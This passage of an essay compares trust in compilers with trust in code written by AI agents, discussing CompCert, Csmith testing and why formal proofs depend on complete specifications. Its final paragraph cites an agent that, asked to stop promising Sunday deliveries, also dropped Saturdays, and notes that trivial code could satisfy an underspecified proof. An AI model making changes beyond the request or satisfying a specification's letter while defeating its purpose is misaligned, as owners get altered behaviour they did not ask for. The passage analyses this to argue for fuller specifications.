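People trust compilers even though compilers have bugs. A study cited in seL4's account of how well proofs hold up in practice used a tool called Csmith to generate test programs for C compilers. As of early 2011, the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong output was a development version of CompCert, which had been tested for about six years of processor time. Much of CompCert has a correctness proof, which took about three person-years and 42,000 lines according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Programmers get by with unverified compilers because millions of people use the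 same few, so someone has usually already reported any serious bug, whereas an agent's new code has not been widely used.

A proof can make up for that lack of history because it covers the specific code the agent wrote. An agent may answer the same request differently each time, but this matters less when a proof checker examines every answer. With a complete formal specification and a proof that the code meets it, an owner would have better grounds for leaving an agent's code unread than most programmers have for ignoring their compiler's output.

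The comparison with compilers fails earlier, at the input. A compiler's input is a program with a largely fixed meaning, so people can say whether the output is faithful to it, but an agent's input is usually an ordinary sentence that several different programs could satisfy. The agent that also dropped Saturdays when asked to stop promising Sunday deliveries could have proved that its code met the specification "no promised date is a Sunday". Code that never promised any date would meet it too. The specification also needs to require that all other dates stay as they were, and an owner has to know the shop's business to see that this is needed.
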